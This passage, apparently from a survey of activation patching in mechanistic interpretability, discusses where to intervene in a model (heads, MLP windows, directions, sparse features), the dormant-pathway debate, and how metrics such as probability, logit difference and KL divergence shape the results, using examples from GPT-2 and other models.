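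These three heads seem to have the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present, so "backup" is a misleading name for them. Their negative INT must come from an interaction with some other part of the model, even though it looks like a sign of redundancy with the Name Movers. The comparison with the original study isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the output and ablated with means, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its effect by all routes and used activations from the three-name prompts.

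Among the heads they report, the biggest change is in Negative Name Mover 10.7, which nobody had labelled a backup. This head normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but raises it by 0.27 when the Name Movers are ablated. That swing of about 1.5 is larger than that of any of the eight backup heads. Wang and colleagues had noticed this reversal too. Much of what looks like repair in this circuit may therefore come from a head that stops lowering the logit difference, rather than from backup heads replacing the Name Movers.

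Pairs of heads can also reveal relationships that scores for single heads don't show. The repetition-detecting heads (Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads) and the Negative Name Movers all have positive INT, but they interact with the S-Inhibition Heads in opposite ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative cross-interaction, as in an AND gate, in all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and one of the nine repetition-detecting heads, because the S-Inhibition Heads depend on the signal from these earlier heads. The cross-interaction was positive in all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and a Negative Name Mover. Ablating S-Inhibition Head 8.6 halves the harm done by both Negative Name Movers, probably because the name they attend to also depends on that head's output.

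Testing every combination of heads soon becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. It also helps to know beforehand what the components do. The interactions in the IOI circuit make sense largely because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the function of each group of heads, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that interactions would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread across many components.

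They did find one interaction that earlier work had not described. For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues had presented the early MLPs of GPT-2 small as a chain in which most rely on the ones before them. In a pure chain, ablating an earlier MLP should make the later ones matter less. This happens between the first MLP and each of the next three, but not between the second and third. Ablating the second lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each partly compensates for the loss of the other, so ablating them one at a time would underestimate the importance of each.

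## Choosing where to intervene

An experimenter could treat two MLPs that compensate for each other as a single component, but would not see what each contributes. The choice of whether to group components comes up at every scale, from whole layers to a single direction in an activation.

Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around the choice of where to intervene. They look for mediators that use as little of the network as possible, explain as much data as possible, explain little besides the behaviour being studied and stay faithful to the original model. These aims conflict. For example, treating the whole network as one mediator would explain all of its behaviour but show nothing about how it works.

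| Site | Number in GPT-2 small | What an effect there leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer and position | 12 per token | which earlier components wrote the information |
| Output of an attention or MLP layer | 24 | which heads or neurons in the layer matter |
| Attention head | 144 | which later components use its output |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | whether it matters only together with others |
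| Connection between components | 32,491 in Li and Janson's representation | what information travels along it |
| Direction or subspace of an activation | unlimited | whether the model normally uses it |
| Learned sparse feature | depends on the trained dictionary | whether the model itself computes with it |

### The residual stream and whole layers

If an experimenter restores the residual stream at every position after some layer, the clean output always returns, because the later layers have no other input. Patching the stream is therefore informative only at selected positions. An effect at one position shows that it already holds information distinguishing the two prompts and that later layers use this information, but not where the information came from. When Meng and colleagues restored the stream at layer 15, for example, the restored vector contained everything that earlier layers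 had written at that token.

Patching the output of one MLP or attention layer isolates what that layer adds, but the effect may have little to do with the task. When testing factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found large effects in the first three layers but disregarded them because the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output on any task.

### Windows of neighbouring layers

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the peak in the middle layers depends on Meng and colleagues restoring ten neighbouring MLPs together. They kept the original model, GPT-2 XL, and again used noise for corruption and probability as the metric. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of three, five and ten layers. They also restored each layer alone and summed the effects over the same windows. With a window of five, for example, the value at layer 4 is the sum of the effects of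 layers 2 to 6.

Restoring a window of layers together produced a peak effect 1.40 times the sum of the layers' separate effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. If the layers acted independently, all three ratios would be 1. For windows of ten, about 37% of the peak effect appeared only when the layers were restored together. With other combinations of window size, corruption method and metric, the joint peak was also typically at least 20% higher than the summed one. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

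Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the excess. When an experimenter restores a single layer, the neighbouring MLPs still write corrupted information into the residual stream, whereas restoring a window replaces their outputs too. The layers in a window may also work together to carry out a step that none of them can do alone. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The weak single-layer peak lies in the same region as the peak for the ten-layer window, so the result doesn't move factual recall to a different part of the model. But the window covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and the height of its peak doesn't measure the effect of any one layer. Much of that height also depends on corrupting the subject with noise rather than replacing it with a different real subject. The patching evidence therefore supports the claim that a broad band of MLPs jointly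 helps to restore a subject that noise has damaged, which is weaker than the claim that a middle layer retrieves the fact.

Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows of layers only if the individual effects are small. They also advise attributing a window's result to the whole window.

### Several layers, and more than one route

Newer models also seem to recall facts over several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completes correctly. Their running example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

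To find where the model finishes processing the subject, they first froze the residual stream at the subject's tokens, so that every later layer received the same vectors there. The earliest layer at which freezing left the answer unchanged averaged 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen.

Then they searched for the layers needed to reach that point. They passed the subject's vectors through only some of the layers and, in the skipped layers, used activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. At each step, they skipped as many layers as they could while the model still answered "German".

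The resulting paths averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as a step, so a single layer was rarely enough. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in LLaMA, so the title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better.

The researchers then let the search end at any layer. This gave a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended deeper, at layer 13.93 on average in LLaMA and 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also produced a working path.

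Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the alternative paths in ordinary runs. The depth of these paths depends on how the experimenter fills in the skipped layers. In LLaMA, the paths ended at layer 17.73 on average when the skipped layers received vectors from the path itself, nearly four layers later than when they received vectors from the other prompt. The length of the paths hardly changed.

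Like the older experiments, these indicate that much of the processing happens at the subject's tokens, well before the final layers. They don't test the claim that MLPs do the retrieval, because Hochman and colleagues kept or skipped whole layers, which contain both attention and MLPs.

### Selecting heads and neurons together

A head or neuron is a more specific site than a layer, but there are far too many groups of heads or neurons to test each one. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses gradient descent to search for a set with a large joint effect. Each component i gets a weight m between 0 and 1, which mixes its computed activation h with its counterfactual activation h′:

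patched activation = (1 − m) × h + m × h′

The search adjusts all the weights at once to increase the effect on the output, minus a penalty:

penalty = λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term favours small sets, and the second pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The final set contains the components with weights above 0.5.

The paper compares this search with two simpler methods that Vig and colleagues used. Top-k selection takes the k components with the largest single effects. Greedy selection adds one component at a time, choosing whichever most increases the joint effect of the set.

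On sentences that test gender bias, the joint search found heads with a larger combined effect than top-k did in 55 of 56 comparisons across seven models. The gains in GPT-2 models were modest. With 20% of the heads of GPT-2 small, the effect on one dataset was 0.115 for the joint search and 0.111 for top-k. The two sets of heads had a Jaccard index of 0.44, which corresponds to an overlap of about 61% if the sets are the same size. Quite different sets of heads can therefore have nearly the same combined effect, so a large effect is weak evidence that a set is the right one.

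The differences were larger in Llama-3.2-1B. On one dataset, top-k's effect fell from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%, so adding heads that ranked highly individually made the set less effective. The joint search had a smaller effect than top-k at 10% (0.366) but a larger one at 40% (2.449).

The joint search doesn't necessarily find the best set. Wherever greedy selection finished within the time limit, it did at least as well as the joint search and usually slightly better. But greedy selection took 357 minutes on GPT-2 medium, while the joint search took less than two. In GPT-2 small, the sets of heads chosen by the two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.64.

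The method used to select neurons also changes where gender bias appears to be located in the model. When each method selected 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, the joint search chose more from the first layer and top-k chose more from later layers. The general importance of the first MLP may explain some of this difference.

The word "neuron" can refer to different sites. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* counts 768 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small, which is the width of an MLP's output. Other researchers use the word for the 3,072 units in the MLP's hidden layer.

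When a search covers both heads and neurons, how the experimenter groups the neurons can also determine whether attention seems to matter at all. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and, by the paper's count, 24,576 neurons, and the search selected almost nothing but neurons. Their combined effect was also much stronger than that of the heads. The search returned a mixture only after each MLP layer was treated as a single component. In LLaMA-13B, on a variable-tracking task, the best set of ten components it found had eight heads and two MLP layers.

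### Connections between components

Patching a single connection can reveal which later components respond to a head's output, whereas patching the head's whole output doesn't. If patching the connection from a Duplicate Token Head to an S-Inhibition Head has an effect, the S-Inhibition Head uses what the Duplicate Token Head writes. A zero effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may also arrive by another route.

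Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads and missed two of the three Name Movers in the IOI circuit. They concluded that finding the full circuit had probably required both path patching and extensive manual inspection. The circuit's score also changes when experimenters ablate connections instead of heads, so choosing a finer unit can change the result as well as add detail.

### Directions and dormant pathways

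An activation can carry several kinds of information at once, and a given kind need not line up with individual neurons. Researchers therefore also patch subspaces, the simplest of which is a single direction. Let v be a vector of length 1, and let h(A) and h(B) be a component's activations on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B along v gives

h(patched) = h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B)) v

Patching along a direction v replaces the part of the activation that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for the v whose patch best produces a chosen change in the output.

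Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

The output is always x. Unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also varies with x but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The table shows what happens when an experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

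| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the activations lie at 5/√2 and 1/√2 along the direction, a difference of 4/√2. Multiplying this difference by the direction gives (2, 2, 0), which the patch adds to (1, 0, 1) to get (3, 2, 1). No input to the network produces these hidden values. The variation comes entirely from unit 1, but the patch transfers half of it to unit 2, which then changes the output. The patch has the same effect as patching unit 3, although unit 3 keeps its old value.

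Many directions in an MLP's hidden activation are disconnected from its output, meaning that changes along them have no effect on it. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected. A method that searches only for an effective patch can combine one of these disconnected directions with a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in the IOI task. They patched between prompts that differ only in which of the two names comes first. Using DAS in GPT-2 small, they found one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, and Wang and colleagues had not found its MLP to contribute much. In the table, a fall of 100% means the patch reduced the logit difference to zero, and a larger fall means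 it reversed the preference between the names.

| What the experimenters patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions switched to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

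Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference, but patching one direction in it nearly halved the difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the MLP's output. They would expect this of a dormant pathway, because that disconnected part supplies the variation. In a similar test on the residual-stream direction, the logit difference still fell by 127.5%. They argue that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

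### Whether a dormant pathway is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that captures real variation will usually have a disconnected part. In their view, finding a smaller effect after removing that part doesn't show that the original result was an illusion.

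They apply the test to unit 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so by this measure even unit 3 would be illusory.

This calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but in the toy network it removes the discrepancy. The rescaled patch changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 5. However, the dormant direction also passes the rescaled test, because its connected part points along (0, 2, 1) as well. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because (0, 2, 1) is the only direction in the hidden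 units that affects the output. The output of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the test can be more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the toy network has more than one valid description, since x − x + x is another way of computing x. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer can turn the supposedly dormant direction into the one that carries the signal. They argue that a real transformer is different because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

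The other disagreement is about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues argue that a patch that switches at most 4.2% of predictions has failed to find any structure, and say that they routinely get much higher rates, such as around 85% in one study of the Alpaca model. Makelov and colleagues in effect answer this objection in their original paper by noting that several components usually share a signal, so patching one of them can shift the logits considerably without changing the top prediction. A high success rate wouldn't settle the matter either, because the dormant direction in the toy network gives exactly the intended output for every pair of inputs.

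The effect of changing the whole MLP is more relevant to a claim about mediation than the effect of changing one direction. When the order of the names changes, all of the MLP's activation changes together, and this does almost nothing to favour the repeated name. The 46.7% effect arises only when one direction changes and the rest stays the same. The MLP could contain two real contributions that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. Wu and colleagues make a good case that the direction reveals something about the network's geometry, but this isn't evidence that the model uses the direction to track the order of names.

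In 2025, Grant and colleagues built a small network with a hidden route. Their example supports the concern about dormant pathways, but it doesn't show how common these pathways are in trained language models.

### Learned sparse features

DAS requires a researcher to decide beforehand what a direction should encode. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, and approximates each activation h as

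h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Most f values are zero on any given input. To patch one feature, an experimenter changes its f to the value it has on another prompt and adds the corresponding change along d to the activation.

This lets researchers study concepts that nobody thought to look for. For example, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) uses only a handful of prompts to identify groups of features that are active together.

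Mueller and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as correlational because training captures patterns in the activations without testing their effects. Intervening on a feature can show that it affects the output, but not that the model treats it as a unit, since the dictionary comes from a separate network. Mueller and colleagues also say that well-trained features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but it is not yet clear how to measure this reliably.

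### Locating a fact and editing it

One practical reason to locate a fact is to edit it, as Meng and colleagues did. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues compared where tracing locates facts with where editing works. According to Hochman and colleagues, Hase's team found that the best places to edit often differ from those that standard localisation methods identify. Makelov and colleagues describe a related finding that an edit can succeed even in weights that supposedly don't contain the fact.

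These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments measure different things. Tracing measures which activations carry the information in the original model, while editing tests where a change to the weights can produce a new answer. Someone who only wants a successful edit can judge a site by how well the edit works. In such cases, Mueller and colleagues recommend prioritising performance on the editing task, but also checking for side effects and how well the edit generalises.

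Makelov and colleagues show how an edit could work in the wrong place. The edits in question are rank-1 edits, which add the product of two vectors, a and b, to an MLP's output weights W:

(W + abᵀ)h = Wh + (b · h)a

The edited MLP adds a multiple of the vector a to its output, and the size of that multiple depends on how far its activation h points along b. Patching the activation along a direction v likewise adds a multiple of a fixed vector, Wv, to the MLP's output. An edit can therefore approximately reproduce the patch if a is Wv and b responds to the subject in question. If the patch works through a dormant pathway, such an edit does too, whether or not the MLP stored the original fact.

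Hochman and colleagues offer a different explanation. The model transforms the subject's representation in several necessary steps, so an edit may succeed by changing one of these steps, even if the fact is not stored there. They did not test this by editing weights. Editing layers that a fact's usual path skips could help compare the explanations. If those edits also worked, it could not be because they changed a necessary step on that path, and a dormant pathway would become more plausible. The alternative paths would complicate the test, because a layer that one path skips may belong to another.

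## Choosing the output metric

A metric reduces the model's whole output, about 50,000 probabilities for GPT-2, to one number, and the choice of metric can change the apparent size of an effect and sometimes its sign. For example, when Makelov and colleagues patched a direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by nearly half, but only 4.2% of predictions changed.

### Five metrics

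Let z(t) be the logit of token t, r the right answer and w a chosen wrong answer. The sums run over the whole vocabulary, and the logarithms are natural.

Probability: P(r) = exp(z(r)) / Σ exp(z(t))

Log probability: log P(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp(z(t))

Logit difference: LD = z(r) − z(w) = log P(r) − log P(w)

KL divergence from the clean run: KL = Σ P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P(t))

Top-answer accuracy: the share of prompts on which r has the highest logit

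For KL divergence, experimenters reverse the usual order and subtract the patched run's value from the counterfactual run's, because a smaller divergence means the output is closer to the clean one.

### How probability distorts the size of an effect

If only two answers are possible, the logit difference determines the probability of the right one:

P(r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−LD))

Suppose that a head always adds 2 to the logit difference. The table shows how the other metrics score it from four starting points.

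| Logit difference | Probability | Rise in probability | Rise in log probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 to −2.6 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.94 | stays wrong |
| −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.00 | becomes right |
| 0 to 2 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.57 | breaks a tie |
| 2 to 4 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.11 | stays right |

Probability exaggerates an attention head's effect when the two answers are about equally likely and understates it elsewhere. Accuracy distorts the effect more, since it changes only when the top answer does. Log probability captures the effect well while the right answer is unlikely, but it can't rise above 0, so it barely changes once the model is confident in the right answer.

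Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of metric changes the results of one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, which uses a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference appears as a jump in probability, and after that layer the log probability barely changes. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and hardly changes elsewhere. They warn that a rank-based metric can make one contributor among many look decisive because it happens to push the answer over the threshold.

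They prefer the logit difference because, apart from a normalisation step, it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, which is a sum of the components' outputs. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore has a measured effect of 1, regardless of the other components' outputs. This applies only to a component's direct effect on the output. Using the logit difference doesn't remove interactions with later components, and noising and denoising gave very different results for Name Mover Head 9.9 even though both were measured in logit difference.

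Ratios of probabilities can distort effects even more. Vig and colleagues' measure of an effect on gender bias equals exp(change in logit difference) − 1, so the effect of about 92.6 in their worked example corresponds to a rise of about 4.5 in logit difference. In a 2023 study of arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues divided the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the counterfactual run, then averaged the result with a similar term for the wrong answer. When Zhang and Nanda applied this metric to GPT-J with token replacement, they found an extremely pronounced peak in the MLP layers. They traced it to the denominator, which is usually tiny after token replacement. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 9, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.

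Probability is a sensible metric when the question is about a probability. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) defines total, direct and indirect effects as changes in the probability of a prediction. A large shift in logits that leaves the probability near zero may not matter to someone concerned with how often a model would treat two people differently.

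### Where factual recall appears to happen

The choice of metric affects one of the best-known patching results, Meng and colleagues' claim that the last subject token is decisive for factual recall. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at every token position, five adjacent layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

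| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the prompt is corrupted by token replacement, the last subject token has a much larger effect on probability than the middle subject tokens do, but nearly the same effect on logit difference. When the prompt is corrupted with noise, the middle tokens have a larger effect on logit difference than the last one. The last token also had a larger effect on probability with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

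The nonlinear relationship between logit difference and probability could explain much of this gap. On these prompts, the clean logit difference in GPT-2 XL averages 6.85. Every prompt also serves as the counterfactual for its partner, so with token replacement the counterfactual logit difference must average −6.85. With two possible answers, a patch that moves the logit difference a quarter of the way from the counterfactual average to the clean one would raise the probability of the right answer to only 3%, while moving it halfway would raise the probability to 50%. Doubling the effect in logit difference would then multiply the effect in probability by about 16. A small advantage for the last subject token in logit difference can therefore look large in probability, though Zhang and Nanda did not test whether this accounts for their ratios.

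### Harmful heads and the floor at zero

Probabilities can't fall below zero, which limits how harmful a component can look. In Zhang and Nanda's first IOI experiment, the experimenters changed the second "John" to "Mary", so the counterfactual run gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a head's clean activation could lower this by 0.03 at most. The effects of the 144 heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so the threshold for a harmful head was

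0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

A head therefore counted as harmful only if it brought the average probability below 0.003. Negative Name Mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and was not detected, although it removed nearly three-quarters of the remaining probability. Both logit difference and KL divergence detected it, as did probability under noise, where the right answer started at 0.13 and could fall further.

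A stronger corruption further lowers the probability of the original answer before patching. This probability was 0.0005 when Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones. With that corruption, they found neither of the two Negative Name Movers using probability as the metric, but still found both using logit difference.

This floor is especially a problem for denoising. In the clean run, the right answer had an average probability of 0.48, so noising a harmful head could have raised it substantially. Noising has the opposite limit on prompts where the model is nearly certain, because the probability can't rise above 1.

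The metrics also disagree about helpful heads. The next table shows what Zhang and Nanda detected on three tasks, always with token replacement.

| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, repeated name altered | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; harmful: 10.7 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; harmful: 10.7, 11.10 |
| IOI, first two names altered | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; harmful: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
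| Greater-than | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; harmful: 10.7 |
| Docstring | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |

Probability gives the shortest list of heads in every row. A short list can still be useful. In the docstring task, it includes 3.0 and 3.6, the two heads that move the answer to the end of the prompt. KL divergence isn't a safe substitute for finding harmful heads, because it missed both Negative Name Movers when the first two names were altered.

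In the greater-than task with noise, even the sign of an effect can depend on the metric. Head 6.1 helps the model when measured by probability or KL divergence, but hurts it when measured by logit difference. This may be partly because Zhang and Nanda defined the logit difference for this task as the sum of the logits of all later years minus the sum for all earlier years. For a war that started in 1720, there are 79 later two-digit endings and 20 earlier ones, so a head that raised every year's logit by 0.1 would raise the metric by 5.9 without favouring later years. Using averages instead of sums would avoid this.

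### What the logit difference leaves out

The logit difference between two answers ignores anything that raises both logits equally. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage because they would not want the IOI circuit to include a head that boosts every name. Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" removes such a head's effect. But that head may be the most important one for a researcher studying how the model works out that a name should come next, and it would score zero on this metric. Log probability would detect the head but wouldn't distinguish it from one that raises only "Mary".

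The result also depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison. A head that lowers the logit of "Rome" by 1 and changes nothing else has an effect of 1 on "Paris" minus "Rome", and none on "Paris" minus "London". Several recent studies therefore subtract the mean logit of multiple alternatives. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models count letters in words, subtracts the mean logit of the two most likely wrong answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of the other nine confidence levels from the logit of the level the model originally chose. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one alternative, but it also shrinks effects that are specific to one. With nine alternatives including "Rome", the head that lowers only "Rome" would have an effect of about 0.11.

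*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options in a multiple-choice question. The paper's reason is that some components support the correct option by lowering the logits of the others, which the correct option's logit alone would not show.

A more serious weakness is that the logit difference can improve when a patch merely damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the wrong answer usually has a much higher probability than the right one in the counterfactual run, so a patch that pushes the output towards uniform probabilities makes the wrong answer less likely and raises the logit difference. In Zhang and Nanda's factual pairs, the average logit difference is 6.85 in the original run and −6.85 in the counterfactual run. A patch that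 made every output equally likely would raise the average from −6.85 to 0, which is a normalised effect of 0.5, without restoring any information about the right answer.

Measuring the two answers separately shows which one a patch affected. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the log probabilities of the clean and counterfactual answers alongside the logit difference. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, reports both a normalised logit difference and how often a patch flips the answer between two labels. A flip counts only if the labels together hold at least 0.30 of the probability, which screens out patches that wreck the output. The normalised logit difference has no such safeguard.

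Datta and colleagues patched Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and scored the patches by logit difference, because probabilities shrink quickly once a token drops out of the top predictions. To measure how far the model suppresses the correct count in its final output, they instead subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the model's actual answer. This second metric is easier to interpret, but they considered it too noisy for ranking components.

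### When KL divergence fits the question

KL divergence suits a claim that a circuit reproduces the model's whole output, rather than just its choice between two answers. For example, the full model might give "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.05 and all other tokens 0.35, while the circuit gives them 0.24, 0.02 and 0.74. The logit difference is unchanged, because "Mary" is 12 times as likely as "John" in both cases. But the KL divergence is at least 0.33 nats, because the combined probability of the two names falls from 0.65 to 0.26.

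KL divergence also penalises a circuit whose logit difference is larger than the model's, because it is zero only when the two output distributions match. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, notes that a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the model's. A search that maximises logit difference can therefore leave out heads that reduce it and produce a circuit that appears to improve on the model. The paper reports that the search performed worse with logit difference than with KL divergence.

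A drawback of KL divergence, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, is that it also tracks variation unrelated to the task. It also doesn't work with attribution patching, which estimates effects from the gradient of the metric, its rate of change as activations change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is ablated, so the gradient there is zero and so is every estimated effect.

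Very small values can also be hard to use. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), an experiment with 48 pairs of prompts gave KL divergences of around 0.00000001. The paper instead reports the share of the five most probable tokens that remain in the top five after patching, which falls from 0.97 when patching the first layers to about 0.67 at layer 32. Both results are possible if the model was almost certain of its next token, but then the overlap mostly reflects changes in the ranking of tokens that the model would hardly ever produce.

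Different metrics can give similar results. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, compares KL divergence with a measure of similarity between internal vectors and finds nearly the same top 20 heads and top 200 neurons with both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work once the model has run, and treating agreement as stronger evidence than any single result. When metrics conflict, they trust logit difference most.

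### Answers longer than one token

All these metrics assume a one-token answer, and many tasks were chosen to fit that assumption. A common workaround for longer answers is to score only the first token. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does this for country names, to stay consistent with the original versions of its tasks. The workaround fails when both answers start with the same token. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the answers 125 and 132 share their first token, so the logit difference is zero in every run.

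*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models that process images read values from bar charts, scores the whole answer. For an answer with tokens a₁ to a_T, the score is

S(a) = Σ log P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

At each step, the experimenter gives the model the earlier tokens of the answer, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing. The original answer's score minus the counterfactual answer's score then replaces the logit difference, and normalising works as before.

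Summing log probabilities over tokens penalizes longer answers. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token answer scores −1.39 and a three-token answer scores −2.08. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) avoids this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, although it uses the result to measure confidence, not to score patches. The correction matters less for patching, because a fixed length penalty cancels when one run's score is subtracted from another's. However, a longer answer still has more tokens whose probabilities a patch can change.

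*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes two ways to extend KL divergence to longer answers. Next-token patching compares the distributions at each step, assuming that the model has produced the expected tokens so far. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of entire sequences, so it also covers what happens after the model departs from the expected answer. The joint version is much harder to compute exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token answers.

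Some behaviours have no short answer to measure. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how components mediate the contrast between long responses, such as one in verse and one in prose. They studied refusal, sycophancy and style in three models. Steering through a few heads selected by their mediation scores worked better than steering through heads chosen with probes. This suggests that the scores identify useful components, but it doesn't test the size of any individual effect.

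### Averaging over prompts

After scoring each prompt, the experimenter has to combine the scores, and the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and a circuit has differences of 3 and 1 on the same prompts.

Ratio of averages: (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5) = 89%

Average of ratios: (3/4 + 1/0.5) / 2 = 138%

The first figure suggests that the circuit falls short of the full model, while the second suggests that it exceeds the full model. The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the two percentages, 75% and 200%, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference. The first prompt therefore counts eight times as much as the second.

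Wang and colleagues divided the IOI circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average, and reported that the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues calculated this percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, which gave substantially higher scores. This implies that the circuit tends to score higher on prompts where the full model's preference is weak.

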